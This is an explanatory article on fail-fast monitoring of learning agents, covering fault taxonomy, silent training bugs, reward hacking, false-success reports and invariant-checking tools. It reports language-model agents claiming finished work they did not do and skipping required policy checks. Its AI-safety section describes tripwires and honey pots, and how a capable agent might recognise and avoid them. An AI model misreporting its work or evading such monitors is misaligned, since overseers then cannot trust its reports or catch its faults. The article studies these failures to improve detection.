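# Fail-fast monitoring of learning agents

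## Fail-fast, silent failure and the parts of a monitor

A fail-fast monitor is a set of automatic checks that runs alongside a learning agent and halts it, or alerts someone, as soon as the agent breaks a condition its operators require. The term "fail-fast" comes from computer engineering, where it describes a component that stops or reports an error at the first sign of one. Without such a monitor, an agent can produce plausible results for weeks while something is wrong, and the people who rely on it discover the problem only after it causes damage.

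A learning agent is a system that chooses actions and whose behaviour comes from training, even if the training has ended. Examples are a robot that learned to walk and a language model that operates a computer. Training repeats a loop, sometimes millions of times. The agent acts or makes a prediction, and a scoring function turns the result into a number, called the reward in reinforcement learning. An update rule then adjusts the agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as a program.

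*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that every autonomous learning agent sometimes has to explore by taking actions whose consequences it does not yet understand. Odd behaviour during training therefore does not prove that anything has broken. The learning loop also improves whatever the scoring function measures, which may differ from what its designer intended. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns reward for covering users with a signal and learns to hover beside them while its battery runs dangerously low. It recommends logging measures of actual task performance separately from the reward, since learning systems often fail silently.

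### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependable computers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

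Suppose a programmer reverses a sign in the scoring function of a warehouse robot, so that dropping a box earns points. The reversed sign is a fault, and it stays dormant until training runs that line of code. Training then moves the robot's weights in the wrong direction, and the bad weights are an error. The failure occurs when the robot drops a customer's box.

A check can apply at any point along this chain. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never cause a failure, because the system overwrites the bad value or never uses it. A check on the robot's weights gives its operators more time to react than a check on dropped boxes, but it will also raise some alarms about errors that would never have caused a failure.

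Their definition measures failure against what the system is for, and a written specification can get that wrong. A system may comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, who sometimes notice only when they see the results. The warehouse robot, for example, is doing well by its own score. A check tests the condition that somebody wrote down, so it will be wrong wherever that condition differs from what people wanted.

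A silent failure is one that produces no signal that anyone or anything acts on. A failure is still silent if its alarm goes to a mailbox nobody reads. Distributed computing, the study of programs that run across many machines, uses nearly the same words for the opposite case. A "fail-silent" component gives correct output or none at all, and Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" only for a component that has stopped delivering anything. That kind of silence is helpful because the machines around the component receive nothing wrong from it and have a chance of noticing that nothing is arriving. The dangerous case for a learning agent is when output keeps coming and is wrong. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure without a warning an "unsignaled failure".

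### From fail-stop processors to fail-fast software

The idea of stopping on purpose took shape in the early 1980s, in research on computers that had to keep working when their parts failed. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, based a design method on a processor that halts automatically on any internal failure, before the effects become visible outside. Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, set out three requirements for a fail-stop processor. It must halt instead of making a wrong change that other processors could see. Other processors must be able to tell that it has halted. Part of its storage must survive so that another processor can read it and take over the work.

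Real processors have none of these properties, and Schneider argued that no finite machine could have them in full, because enough failures would also disable its error detection. His approximation, which holds for up to *k* failures, has *k* + 1 processors run the same program and send every write request to 2*k* + 1 storage processes, each on its own machine. If the requests disagree, the storage processes trigger a halt. To guard against a single failure, the design needs two copies of the program and three of the storage.

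The comparison catches broken hardware, since separate machines tend to break independently, but it misses a mistake in the program, because every copy repeats it. Two copies of a badly trained agent would also agree with each other, so a monitor for learning agents needs another standard of correctness.

It is also hard to tell when a machine has halted, because on a network with no upper limit on message delay, a halted machine looks the same as a slow one. *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Sabel and Marzullo, 1994) starts from the result that crashes cannot be detected reliably in such a system. In practice, engineers set a time limit and accept that they will sometimes mistake a slow machine for a halted one.

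Accounts such as the blog post *Background on "fail fast"* (2024) trace the word "fail-fast" to Jim Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), a report written at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers. Schneider had already listed the word among his keywords, but Gray turned it into working practice. He asked for modules that either work properly or stop. Each program routinely checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and if it finds an error, it signals a failure and stops. A module may be too broken to signal, so Gray has hardware modules regularly send an "I am alive" message or reset a timer, and a missed message counts as an alarm.

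In a Tandem system, a faulty part could stop without bringing down the whole system because a spare took over. Gray's survey covered more than 2,000 Tandem systems over seven months and found 166 reported failures, or one per system every 7.8 years. He thought customers reported only about half of all failures, which brings the figure down to 3.8 years. Conventional well-managed systems of the time failed about once every two weeks.

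Gray also conjectured that most faults left in mature software are transient, so a failed program will usually work if it is reset and tried again. This applies poorly to learning agents, because if the fault lies in what the agent learned, a restart loads the same weights and the behaviour is likely to return. Halting the agent gives people time to repair the fault but does not fix it.

In *Fail Fast*, Shore (2004) argues for failing fast to ordinary programmers, using the example of a program that reads its maximum number of connections from a configuration file. A cautious programmer might have the program fall back on a default of 10 if the entry is missing. Someone then mistypes the entry during an upgrade, and everything seems fine until customers run into slowdowns that take days to explain. If the program had stopped with a message naming the missing entry and the file, the fix would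 have taken thirty seconds. Shore's main tool is the assertion, a line of code that tests a condition and fails if it is false, and he places assertions as close as possible to where the problem starts.

He did not want products to crash in front of customers, though. In his batch-processing example, the program catches the error at the top level, pages an administrator and moves on to the next item. The program reports the error immediately, but how much of the system stops is a separate decision. Likewise, a monitor on a learning agent can either halt the agent or raise an alert and let it keep running.

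### Trip wires in AI safety

Gray and Shore wrote about components that don't tend to find ways around a check. Writers on AI safety applied the idea to agents that might. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included "tripwires" among the ways to limit what a powerful AI can do. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, developers would test the system's behaviour, abilities or content without its knowledge and shut it down if it crossed some boundary. They might add "honey pots", bait that leads an AI with bad aims to reveal itself. *Superintelligence 13* itself comments that tripwires seem to stall a dangerous system without providing a way to use it safely at full capacity.

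Amodei and colleagues applied the idea to reward hacking in ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent hacks its reward when it exploits a loophole in its scoring function instead of doing the task. They suggested planting a few plausible vulnerabilities as trip wires, which an agent with the right objective would leave alone, then monitoring them and stopping the agent as soon as it exploits one. They cautioned that this does not solve reward hacking, though it may reduce the risk or at least help with diagnosis. A sufficiently capable agent might recognize a trip wire, avoid it, and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

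That last possibility limits what anyone can conclude from a trip wire that never fires. When Shore's assertion passes, the entry was in the file, but an agent that leaves the bait alone may have either learned the right objective or recognised the bait. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a trip wire that needs no bait. It deactivates any agent that scores much higher than anyone expected, on the assumption that the agent is altering the score directly. Its weakness is that the expectation may be too low, in which case it would also shut down an agent that had found a brilliant, legitimate solution.

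### Signal, condition, threshold and response

Four terms help describe the structure these proposals share. A constraint is a condition that an agent's operators require its state, training or actions to meet. An invariant is a constraint that should hold at every step of a correct run. A check tests one constraint once and returns yes or no. A monitor is a set of checks, each with its threshold and the response it triggers.

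A spending limit is one of the simplest checks. A hypothetical company uses a language model to run data-processing jobs on rented cloud machines, and it wants to cap what the agent can spend in an hour. The model writes requests, and the ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries them out. The figures that follow are invented.

The signal is the quantity the check reads, here the total charges over the past 60 minutes. The company takes it from the cloud provider's billing records, because a fault that makes the agent spend wrongly could also make its own account of the spending wrong. The condition is that this total stays at or below the threshold, 60 dollars. The response is that the harness refuses further purchases and pages an operator.

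Refusing purchases does little harm in this setting, but stopping is not always safe. The robot helicopter that Amodei and colleagues describe overrides its learned policy when it comes too close to the ground, and spins its propellers to gain height. A designer who wants a monitor to halt an agent first has to know the agent's safe state, a condition in which it can stop without causing harm.

On a normal day the agent spends 20 dollars an hour. A fault then makes it rent machines that no job uses, at 2 dollars a minute. After 20 minutes the hourly total passes 60 dollars and the check correctly raises an alarm, but the company has already lost 40 dollars. Those 20 minutes are the detection delay, the time between the start of a failure and the first alarm acted on. The delay grows if the billing records arrive late or the harness is slow to respond.

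At the end of the month, the agent has a rush of real work and spends 70 dollars in an hour. The check fires again, a false alarm that stops useful jobs.

Now suppose the fault wastes only 50 cents a minute. The hourly total climbs to 50 dollars and stays there, because old charges drop out of the 60-minute window as fast as new ones enter it. The check never fires, and the company loses 720 dollars a day until somebody reads the invoice. This is a miss, and the failure is silent. During ordinary hours, when the total is 20 dollars, the check does not fire and nothing is wrong, which is correct silence.

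A stricter threshold of 40 dollars would catch the fast fault after 10 minutes and the slow one after 40, but it would also halt the agent in every busy hour that costs more than 40 dollars. A threshold of 100 dollars would let the month-end rush through, but the fast fault would run for 40 minutes and the slow one would go unnoticed. No threshold can both let the rush through and catch the slow fault, because the first requires a limit of at least 70 dollars and the second a limit below 50.

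The same thing happens over a longer record. Suppose the company replays 1,000 logged hours against three thresholds, and 20 of those hours each contain a separate failure.

| Threshold (dollars per hour) | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 | 49 | 2 | 931 |
| 60 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 970 |
| 100 | 8 | 1 | 12 | 979 |

Moving from 100 dollars to 40 removes ten misses and adds 48 false alarms. Alarm precision, the share of alarms that point to a real failure, falls from 89 per cent (8 of 9) to 27 per cent (18 of 67). An operator who finds nothing wrong on nearly three out of four alarms may soon stop answering them, and real failures would then be silent even when the monitor detects them.

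A different signal can sometimes reduce both false alarms and missed faults. If each job normally costs a dollar, an hour of the month-end rush has 70 jobs for 70 dollars, while an hour of the slow fault has 20 jobs for 50 dollars, or 2.50 dollars a job. An hourly spending limit can't catch the fault without also flagging the rush, but a limit of 1.50 dollars a job can. That limit would still raise a false alarm on a batch of jobs that were expensive for a good reason.

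## Why learning agents fail without a signal

The spending limit could catch a fault because the cloud provider kept a record that the fault could not alter. Most signals people monitor in a learning agent are less independent. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, comes from the same computation that may be broken. In reinforcement learning, the agent also produces much of the data its developers use to judge it, and the reward is both the training target and the usual measure of progress. A language model's report that it has finished a job comes from the same model that may have done the job badly.

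### Training adapts to the fault

The research project BigScience trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, between March and July 2022. The model was far too large for one graphics processor (GPU). According to BigScience's technical notes, *tr11 176B ML*, the run used 384 GPUs and split the model's layers across groups of four. A few layers, called layer norms, were small enough to copy in full onto each GPU in a group, and those copies should have stayed identical.

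For each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which sets the direction and size of the change to every weight. If the gradient's overall length exceeds a limit, here 1.0, clipping shrinks it to that limit so that one unusual batch can't change the weights too much. Because of a bug in the optimiser, which applies these changes, the copied layers got clipped gradients on only the first GPU of each group. With a gradient of length 4, the first GPU used a quarter of it and the other three used all of it, so the copies drifted apart.

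*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2025), which presents a tool for catching such errors, reports that the drift between the GPUs' copies went unnoticed for 10 days. The bug raised no error message, and the loss and accuracy looked normal because each GPU kept using its own copy and training lowered the loss of the network with the mismatched copies in place. The mismatch causes harm when someone merges the pieces into a single model, to deploy it or to continue training on a different arrangement of GPUs.

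To measure that harm, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model. Merging the copies raised validation loss by 1.1 per cent after 2,000 steps and by 3.1 per cent after 4,000. The BLOOM developers escaped the worst of this because they found the drift while investigating another error, before anyone used the model. An hourly script checked that the training job was running or scheduled, but it raised no alarm because the job was running the whole time.

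Jiang and colleagues give conflicting timelines for the repair. They write in one place that the developers took 12 days to diagnose and resolve the problem, and in another that detection took 10 days and the repair 9 more. The project's code history gives a firmer date. *Sync layer norm* (thomasw21, 2022), a workaround that averaged the copies across GPUs, was under review on 24 and 25 March, about two weeks after the run began on 11 March. A colleague called it a stopgap until the team could fix the higher-precision weights that the optimiser keeps, and one of its tests still crashed on resuming from a saved state. If the bug was active from the first day, the 12-day figure ends on 23 March, close to the workaround, while the 19-day total ends on 30 March and may include the lasting repair.

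The faulty optimiser came from DeepSpeed, an open-source training library. DeepSpeed's later corrections include clipping on every GPU that shares a layer. The same optimiser has since had another silent fault. According to DeepSpeed's description of the fix, gradient totals that should have matched on two GPUs disagreed just before the weight update.

### The agent generates its own data

A reinforcement learning agent's actions affect the data it learns from next, so a fault can change that data, unlike in a model trained on a fixed collection of text. Suppose the warehouse robot can choose which box to pick up, but its gripper is weak and it drops heavy ones. Training steers it towards light boxes. Soon its logs contain few heavy boxes, and the share of dropped boxes falls even though the gripper is still weak.

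Language models trained by reinforcement learning can have a less visible version of this problem. Developers usually run two programs, a sampler that generates answers quickly and a trainer that computes changes to the weights. Both load the same weights, so they should assign the same probability to each word. But they do the arithmetic in different orders, and sometimes at different precision, so their probabilities differ.

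BF16, a 16-bit number format common in this work, rounds coarsely. The next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.0078. If the trainer raises a weight from 1 to 1.003 and then copies it to the sampler in BF16, the copy rounds back to 1, so the sampler keeps using the old value.

The difference matters because PPO, a widely used update rule, divides a word's probability under the current weights by its probability when the sampler wrote it. If the ratio leaves a set band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, PPO can remove that word's contribution to the update, which keeps the agent from changing too much at once. Suppose the sampler gave a word a probability of 0.40 and the trainer, with identical weights, computes 0.50. The ratio should be 1 but is 1.25. If the answer earned an above-average reward, PPO discards the word's contribution even though the agent has not changed.

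Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026), in *defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in trl*, call this "phantom" clipping. They studied it in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, and report that it prevents training from converging. They attribute it to differences in numerical precision, and the sources of error they list include the rounding of weights sent to the sampler. Qi, Liu and colleagues reached a related diagnosis in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025). They moved both programs to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps and a narrower range, and training became more stable.

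Neither program crashes, and each can pass its own tests. Developers see a run that learns slowly or stalls, which could equally be caused by a hard task or a badly chosen learning rate. The sampler writes the next batch of answers with weights already shaped by the faulty updates, so the reward graph isn't an independent check. To find the fault, developers have to compare the probabilities that the two programs assign to the same words.

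### The score is also the target

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, so a monitor that tracked only the score would not have detected the failure.

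Training tends to remove faults that lower an agent's score, because behaviour that avoids them scores higher, and it reinforces faults that raise the score. The faults that survive a long training run are therefore more likely to be ones that the score does not penalise, so a developer who uses that score as an alarm is likely to miss them.

A score can also credit bad work from agents that nobody trained to exploit it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites Cao and colleagues' analysis of a customer-service benchmark that grades agents on the final state of a database. They found that between 27 and 78 per cent of the recorded successes breached procedure, for example by skipping a required policy check or inventing a communication. They relied partly on language models to find these breaches, so the exact shares are uncertain. An agent trained on such a score would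 have little reason to stop skipping the checks.

### Fluent output hides the error

Ordinary software that fails halfway through a job often leaves an error code or a half-written file, but a language model can end a failed job by confirming a refund it never issued. Advani calls this false success and measured it on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks that compares the final database with the correct one. Of 9,876 conversations by eight families of models, 1,730 failed. In 616 of those, the agent's last message claimed that the work was done. In 753, the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed over to a person, and the other 361 were ambiguous.

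About 6 per cent of all conversations were false successes, and these made up 36 per cent of the failures. That share ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in the failed cases it tended to explain why the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

Task design also seems to matter. False successes made up 45 and 47 per cent of failures in airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, but 3 per cent in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the result independently. Advani does not claim that this check caused the lower rate, because telecom was the only domain that had it and produced only 15 false successes.

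On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Agents reported success in 76 per cent of the 1,879 failed runs that had an explicit report. That figure covers older models, including GPT-4o, and only two of the four agent designs in the data. The other two designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so their reports gave no information about the outcome.

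A common remedy is to have a second language model read the transcript and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with several kinds of instruction, and measured how often each rated a random false success as more suspect than a random real one. The best judge scored 0.64, where guessing would score 0.5, and giving it the full task specification did not help. The judges gave credit for confident wording, and even tended to rate agents that admitted failure as worse than agents that falsely claimed success. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

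A much simpler program learned from labelled examples which words and word pairs accompany false success, and it scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Among 1,000 conversations that are either real or false successes, about 70 are false. If reviewers read the 100 that the program ranks as most suspect, they find about 50 of those 70, compared with about 9 using the best judge's ranking. About half of the program's flags are still false alarms, and its score drops below 0.7 when it moves between airline and retail tasks, in either direction. Advani recommends using the program to choose what people review, and checking the system's state directly where the stakes are high.

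Work on computer-aided design supports checking the result. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) had language models build mechanical parts and declare when they were done. Among valid parts that an agent declared finished without seeing measurements of the final shape, 18.3 per cent were wrong (22 of 120). In two set-ups that supplied the measurements before the agent declared the part finished, 4.0 and 4.5 per cent were wrong. Many of the wrong parts also had a wrong outer dimension, which an ordinary inspection would catch later.

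Running the agent several times and comparing the answers is a weaker safeguard. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) studied coding agents that repaired software incorrectly, and found that a model's five wrong attempts at a task were nearly identical. The agent had misread the problem the same way each time. Different models also failed on many of the same tasks. GPT-5 and Llama 4 both failed silently on about half of the tasks where at least one of them did. Redundancy has the same limit in Schneider's fail-stop design, where copies of a program repeat its mistakes.

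Fluent answers can also hide faults in the systems that serve a model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and early September. From 5 August, one bug sent 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

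Anthropic tested its models with benchmarks and tried changes on a small group of users first, but neither method revealed the three bugs that were lowering the quality of Claude's responses. One reason, according to Anthropic, was that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a response with an error in the middle could still end in an answer that passed. The evaluations were also noisy enough to hide a small drop in quality. Users did complain, but the bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have shown them the fault. Anthropic's remedies included making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve users.

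### What a silent failure costs

A simple model separates the cost of the silence from the cost of the fault itself:

expected loss = failure rate × (detection delay × damage per hour + repair cost)

The failure rate is the number of failures expected in a period, such as a month, and the result is the expected loss over that period.

In the cloud-spending example, the fast fault costs 40 dollars before the 60-dollar limit catches it. The slow fault wastes money at a quarter of the rate, but it costs 21,600 dollars if nobody notices it until the invoice arrives 30 days later. If each fault occurs once a month and takes 200 dollars of an engineer's time to repair, the expected monthly losses are 240 dollars for the fast fault and 21,800 dollars for the slow one. The slow fault costs about 90 times as much because it lasts much longer.

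BLOOM trained on 384 GPUs for 240 hours before anyone detected the drift, a total of 92,160 GPU-hours. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* puts the whole run at about 1 million compute hours, so those ten days made up roughly 9 per cent of it. The 92,160 GPU-hours are the exposure, the amount of work at risk while the fault was active. All of that work would have been wasted only if the team had discarded it, but they merged the drifted copies instead. If the drift destroyed, for example, a tenth of the work's value, the damage before detection was 9,216 GPU-hours. Nobody has published a measurement of the true fraction.

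The conflicting repair times also affect the second term. If all 384 GPUs had stood idle during the repair, a nine-day repair would have lost 82,944 GPU-hours, and a two-day repair (the difference between the 10-day and 12-day figures) would have lost 18,432. Both numbers are upper bounds because the published accounts do not establish that the GPUs were idle.

The model also assumes that damage builds up at a steady rate, but it often doesn't. In the small reproduction of the BLOOM bug, doubling the number of training steps nearly tripled the harm from merging. The share of requests affected by Anthropic's routing bug was 20 times as large in its worst hour as at the start. In both cases, catching the fault early would have prevented the most harm, but that was also when it was hardest to detect.

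### Errors that training absorbs

One could object that much of this worry is misplaced, because training tolerates a great deal of error. Each gradient is already noisy because it comes from a small sample of the data, and later steps can correct one that is slightly wrong. Similarly, the computers that Avižienis and colleagues describe overwrite many bad values before those values do harm. If training recovers in this way, a monitor that halts it at every wrong number would waste more than it saved.

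A defective chip can produce a wrong result without raising an error, which is called silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) notes that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every nine days, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. These figures include only the corruption that people noticed.

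Earlier research mostly simulated such errors. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they failed tests for silent corruption, and paired each with a healthy one. They trained identical models on both, using software that fixes the order of every calculation. Healthy machines then produce identical results, so any difference within a pair comes from the defect.

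To see how often the errors occurred, they compared the results of each block of the model and replaced wrong values with correct ones before the next block used them. Three of the 15 machines made no errors in this test. On the worst machine, about 2.9 per cent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while on others the rate was below one in a billion. The errors came in bursts, and some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100.

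Next they let the errors run through a whole training step, measured the effect on the gradient, and reset the weights before the following step. These results support the objection. The error reached at most about 5 per cent of the size of the true gradient on any machine, and on most machines it never exceeded 2 per cent.

In the last experiment, the errors accumulated without correction. The loss during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, stayed close to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's to a different solution. During fine-tuning, a shorter stage that adapts a model to a particular task, most faulty machines produced models that performed about as well as the healthy machine's. On some, however, the loss suddenly spiked, and some spikes ruined the weights completely.

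Training absorbed most of the corruption by the measures Ma and colleagues used, and the different solutions it reached were not necessarily worse. But the pretraining loss looked normal whether a defect was harmless or would later destroy a model, so a developer watching it could not have told which kind was present. The tolerance is also easier to explain for scattered errors, which can partly cancel out, than for a bug like BLOOM's, which treated the same copies differently at every step where clipping applied.

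The provider's tests had caught all 15 machines, so the experiments don't cover defects that those tests miss. The tests run only when no customer is using a machine, and a large training run can occupy one for months. Some of the 15 were healthy at first and began to fail only after someone had used them for training.

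## Checks on the training process

The cheapest checks on a training run read numbers that the program already computes. Nearly every run logs the loss and the gradient norm, the overall length of the gradient. If the gradient has *n* entries, one for each weight, the norm is

‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

A monitor can raise an alarm when either number jumps or when the loss stops falling. A jump may come from a broken calculation, an unusual batch of data, or a learning rate that is too high. A flat loss may mean the weights have stopped changing or the model has learned all it can. Someone also has to set the alarm. During the training of BloombergGPT, a financial language model, the loss stayed flat for seven days before a developer noticed, according to Jiang and colleagues.

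Both numbers summarise a whole training step, so a small fault barely changes them. Suppose a gradient has a million entries of 0.001, and so a norm of 1. If a bug sets 100 of them to zero, the norm falls to 0.99995, and ordinary variation between batches hides the change.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a similar fault at ByteDance. A gradient-norm alarm fired more than 3,000 steps into a run on about a thousand GPUs. The alarm was correct, but engineers spent five days switching options and replacing components without finding the cause. The cause was a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on the timing of parallel operations, and it had corrupted a few rows of the gradient for the model's word table. When the loss first differed from that of a correct run, it was off by 0.00001 on a value between 4 and 5.

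A not-a-number test checks for NaN, the code computers use for the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN. One NaN in the gradient therefore makes the whole norm NaN, and clipping can then spread it to every weight in a single update. The test takes little compute and rarely raises a false alarm, although some 16-bit training programs are designed to tolerate an occasional infinite or NaN gradient by skipping that update. It can't detect wrong values that are finite, such as the drifting weights in BLOOM.

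Some checks need only one batch of data and can run before training starts. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) combines 18 of them, including tests for NaN. One compares the first loss with a known value. An untrained classifier should spread its probability roughly evenly over its *C* categories, which gives a loss near ln *C*, or 2.30 for ten categories. Another trains on a single batch and tests whether the loss drops to a tenth of its starting value, because a working model can memorise a few examples. A third replaces one example in the batch and tests whether the outputs for the rest stay the same. This check found a bug in a published image model whose predictions depended on the other images in the batch.

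Gwardys injected bugs into 191 models of types not used to develop the tool. The checks caught 78 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for a monitor that tracked activations, gradients and loss during training. Injected bugs may be easier to catch than real ones, since the same person chose the bugs and wrote the checks.

### How TrainCheck finds invariants

Jiang and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, still describe the use of coarse, noisy, periodically sampled signals as normal practice. They helped develop TrainCheck, a tool that checks rules about what happens inside a training step.

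The project began with a study of 88 silent errors. Seventy came from issue reports on software libraries, 16 from discussion forums and two from industrial reports. User code and training frameworks each caused 32 per cent of the errors. Mathematical operations and hardware caused 12 per cent each, compilers 8 per cent and other factors 4 per cent. The study included only well-documented errors with a known cause, so these shares may not hold for undiagnosed errors.

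Many of the mistakes were simple. In one program, the user forgot to clear the gradients before computing new ones, so gradients accumulated from step to step. In another, images came out at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 224 by 224, which slowed every step while the loss kept changing. Jiang and colleagues concluded that such errors look random in the loss but break simple, exact rules at the step where they occur.

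TrainCheck derives those rules from programs that work, such as official tutorials, because libraries change constantly and writing the rules by hand would take too long. It wraps the library's functions and records each call with its inputs and outputs. It also records changes to the model and the optimiser, along with context such as the step number and the GPU. Saving every weight would be too slow, so it stores a hash, a short fingerprint that almost always changes if any value does.

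TrainCheck then fills in five templates with the functions and variables it has recorded.

| Template | Rule | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Two values stay equal, even as they change | Copies of a layer on two GPUs match |
| EventContain | One event happens during another | An optimiser step changes the weights |
| APISequence | Certain calls all occur, in order | The program clears old gradients before computing new ones |
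| APIArg | An argument stays the same, or differs, across calls | Each data-loading process gets its own random seed |
| APIOutput | A call's output meets a condition | A function returns as many examples as it received |

Most candidate rules hold only in some circumstances. In BLOOM's training, for example, only the copied layers should match across GPUs. TrainCheck sorts the recorded cases into those where a candidate rule held and those where it failed. It collects the conditions common to all the cases where the rule held, and tests whether they exclude every case where it failed. If they don't, it adds conditions or splits the cases into groups and tries again. It drops any condition that is also true of every failed case, since that condition can't help separate the failed cases from the rest. If no set of conditions separates them, it discards the rule.

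In a simplified example based on BLOOM, two copies of a weight matched, and the recorded conditions were that the program had not split the layer, that the values were on GPUs, and that the two GPUs had different positions in their group. The second condition was also true of the failed cases, so TrainCheck removed it. Written out, the remaining invariant is:

For every layer parameter *p*, training step *t*, and pair of GPUs *i* and *j* in the same group:
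if tensor_model_parallel(*p*) = False, then Wᵢ(*p*, *t*) = Wⱼ(*p*, *t*)

Wᵢ(*p*, *t*) is the value of parameter *p* on GPU *i* after step *t*, and the flag is False for layers that the program copies instead of splitting. A filter that kept only frequently true rules would have discarded this rule, because the weights matched in one case for every 38 in which they differed.

The invariant came from training a much smaller model on two GPUs with an optimiser that did not have the bug. In a reproduction of the BLOOM fault, clipping first took effect in the second step and TrainCheck reported a violation in the third. A difference of 0.00000001 in one value is enough to trigger a violation. The violations occurred only in copied layers, which directed attention to how the optimiser handled those layers.

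### What TrainCheck caught and missed

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, six from their study and 14 that they collected afterwards. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Its reports identified the exact cause in ten cases and pointed close to it in the other eight.

They also tested detectors that looked for spikes, missing trends or statistical outliers in the loss, accuracy and gradient norm. They counted an alarm as a detection only if it did not also appear in the corrected program. Together, the detectors caught two of the 20 errors, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. The outlier detector fired throughout training no matter how they tuned it, partly because the loss normally falls quickly at first. The detectors used one fixed configuration for all 20 errors, so a developer who tuned them to a particular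 run might do somewhat better.

One of the two bugs TrainCheck missed made a program miscalculate the total number of training steps and stop early. Every step it ran was correct, and TrainCheck does not track ordinary Python numbers such as a step count because that would slow training too much. The other bug was in a function for saving the model. It affected only that function's local variables, which TrainCheck does not record, and did not affect training.

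Jiang and colleagues measured false alarms on 63 programs with no known bugs. The false-positive rate stayed below 2 per cent with five or six similar programs to learn from, and below 5 per cent with two or three. But six programs can yield about 3,000 invariants, and if 2 per cent of them fired on a correct run, an engineer would have 60 false alarms to read. Jiang and colleagues cut the 3,000 to 100, favouring functions that are important, less tested or likely to change. At the same rate, 100 invariants would give two false alarms.

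In a harder case, a user's model stopped learning after a move to multi-GPU training. TrainCheck's invariants came from a single program that trained a different kind of network. It reported 100 violations, of which 52 were real. Most of the real ones came from the same fault. The user had created the optimiser before preparing the model for several GPUs. That preparation replaced the model's weights, so the optimiser kept updating the old ones, which the model no longer used. Of the 48 false alarms, 26 flagged the model for never calling a function that it did not need.

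TrainCheck also has less to record when it checks fewer invariants. With 100 chosen at random, it usually slowed training by less than 2 per cent. Training took 1.4 and 1.6 times as long on two toy programs, because their steps are so short that any recording adds proportionally more time. These figures measure only the slowdown, and a random selection may leave out the invariant that a particular fault would break.

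Detection also depends on which example programs supply the invariants. For the 18 errors that TrainCheck could catch, invariants from two earlier configurations of the same program found 91 per cent on average, while those from five randomly chosen tutorials found 76 per cent. One fault involved a feature that only one of 15 available tutorials used.

TrainCheck reads Python code, and it interferes with compilers that speed up that code, including PyTorch's widely used torch.compile. These compilers also have silent bugs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents 116 confirmed cases in which compiled models gave wrong outputs without raising an error. Five existing testing tools together caught 33.8 per cent of the bugs in the paper's benchmark. One compiler bug had kept OLMo, a large language model, from training properly.

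### Comparison with a reference run

An invariant can confirm that two copies of a number match, but both may be wrong. Developers can test the number itself by running a second program that should perform the same calculation and comparing the results.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, compare a program that trains on many GPUs with a simpler one that runs on a single GPU. Both start from the same weights and process the same data for one step. TTrace reassembles the pieces of each tensor (a large array of numbers) from the different GPUs and computes the relative error

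‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the tensor in the reference and B the one in the program under test.

A small difference is normal because computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Splitting a calculation across GPUs changes the order of many sums.

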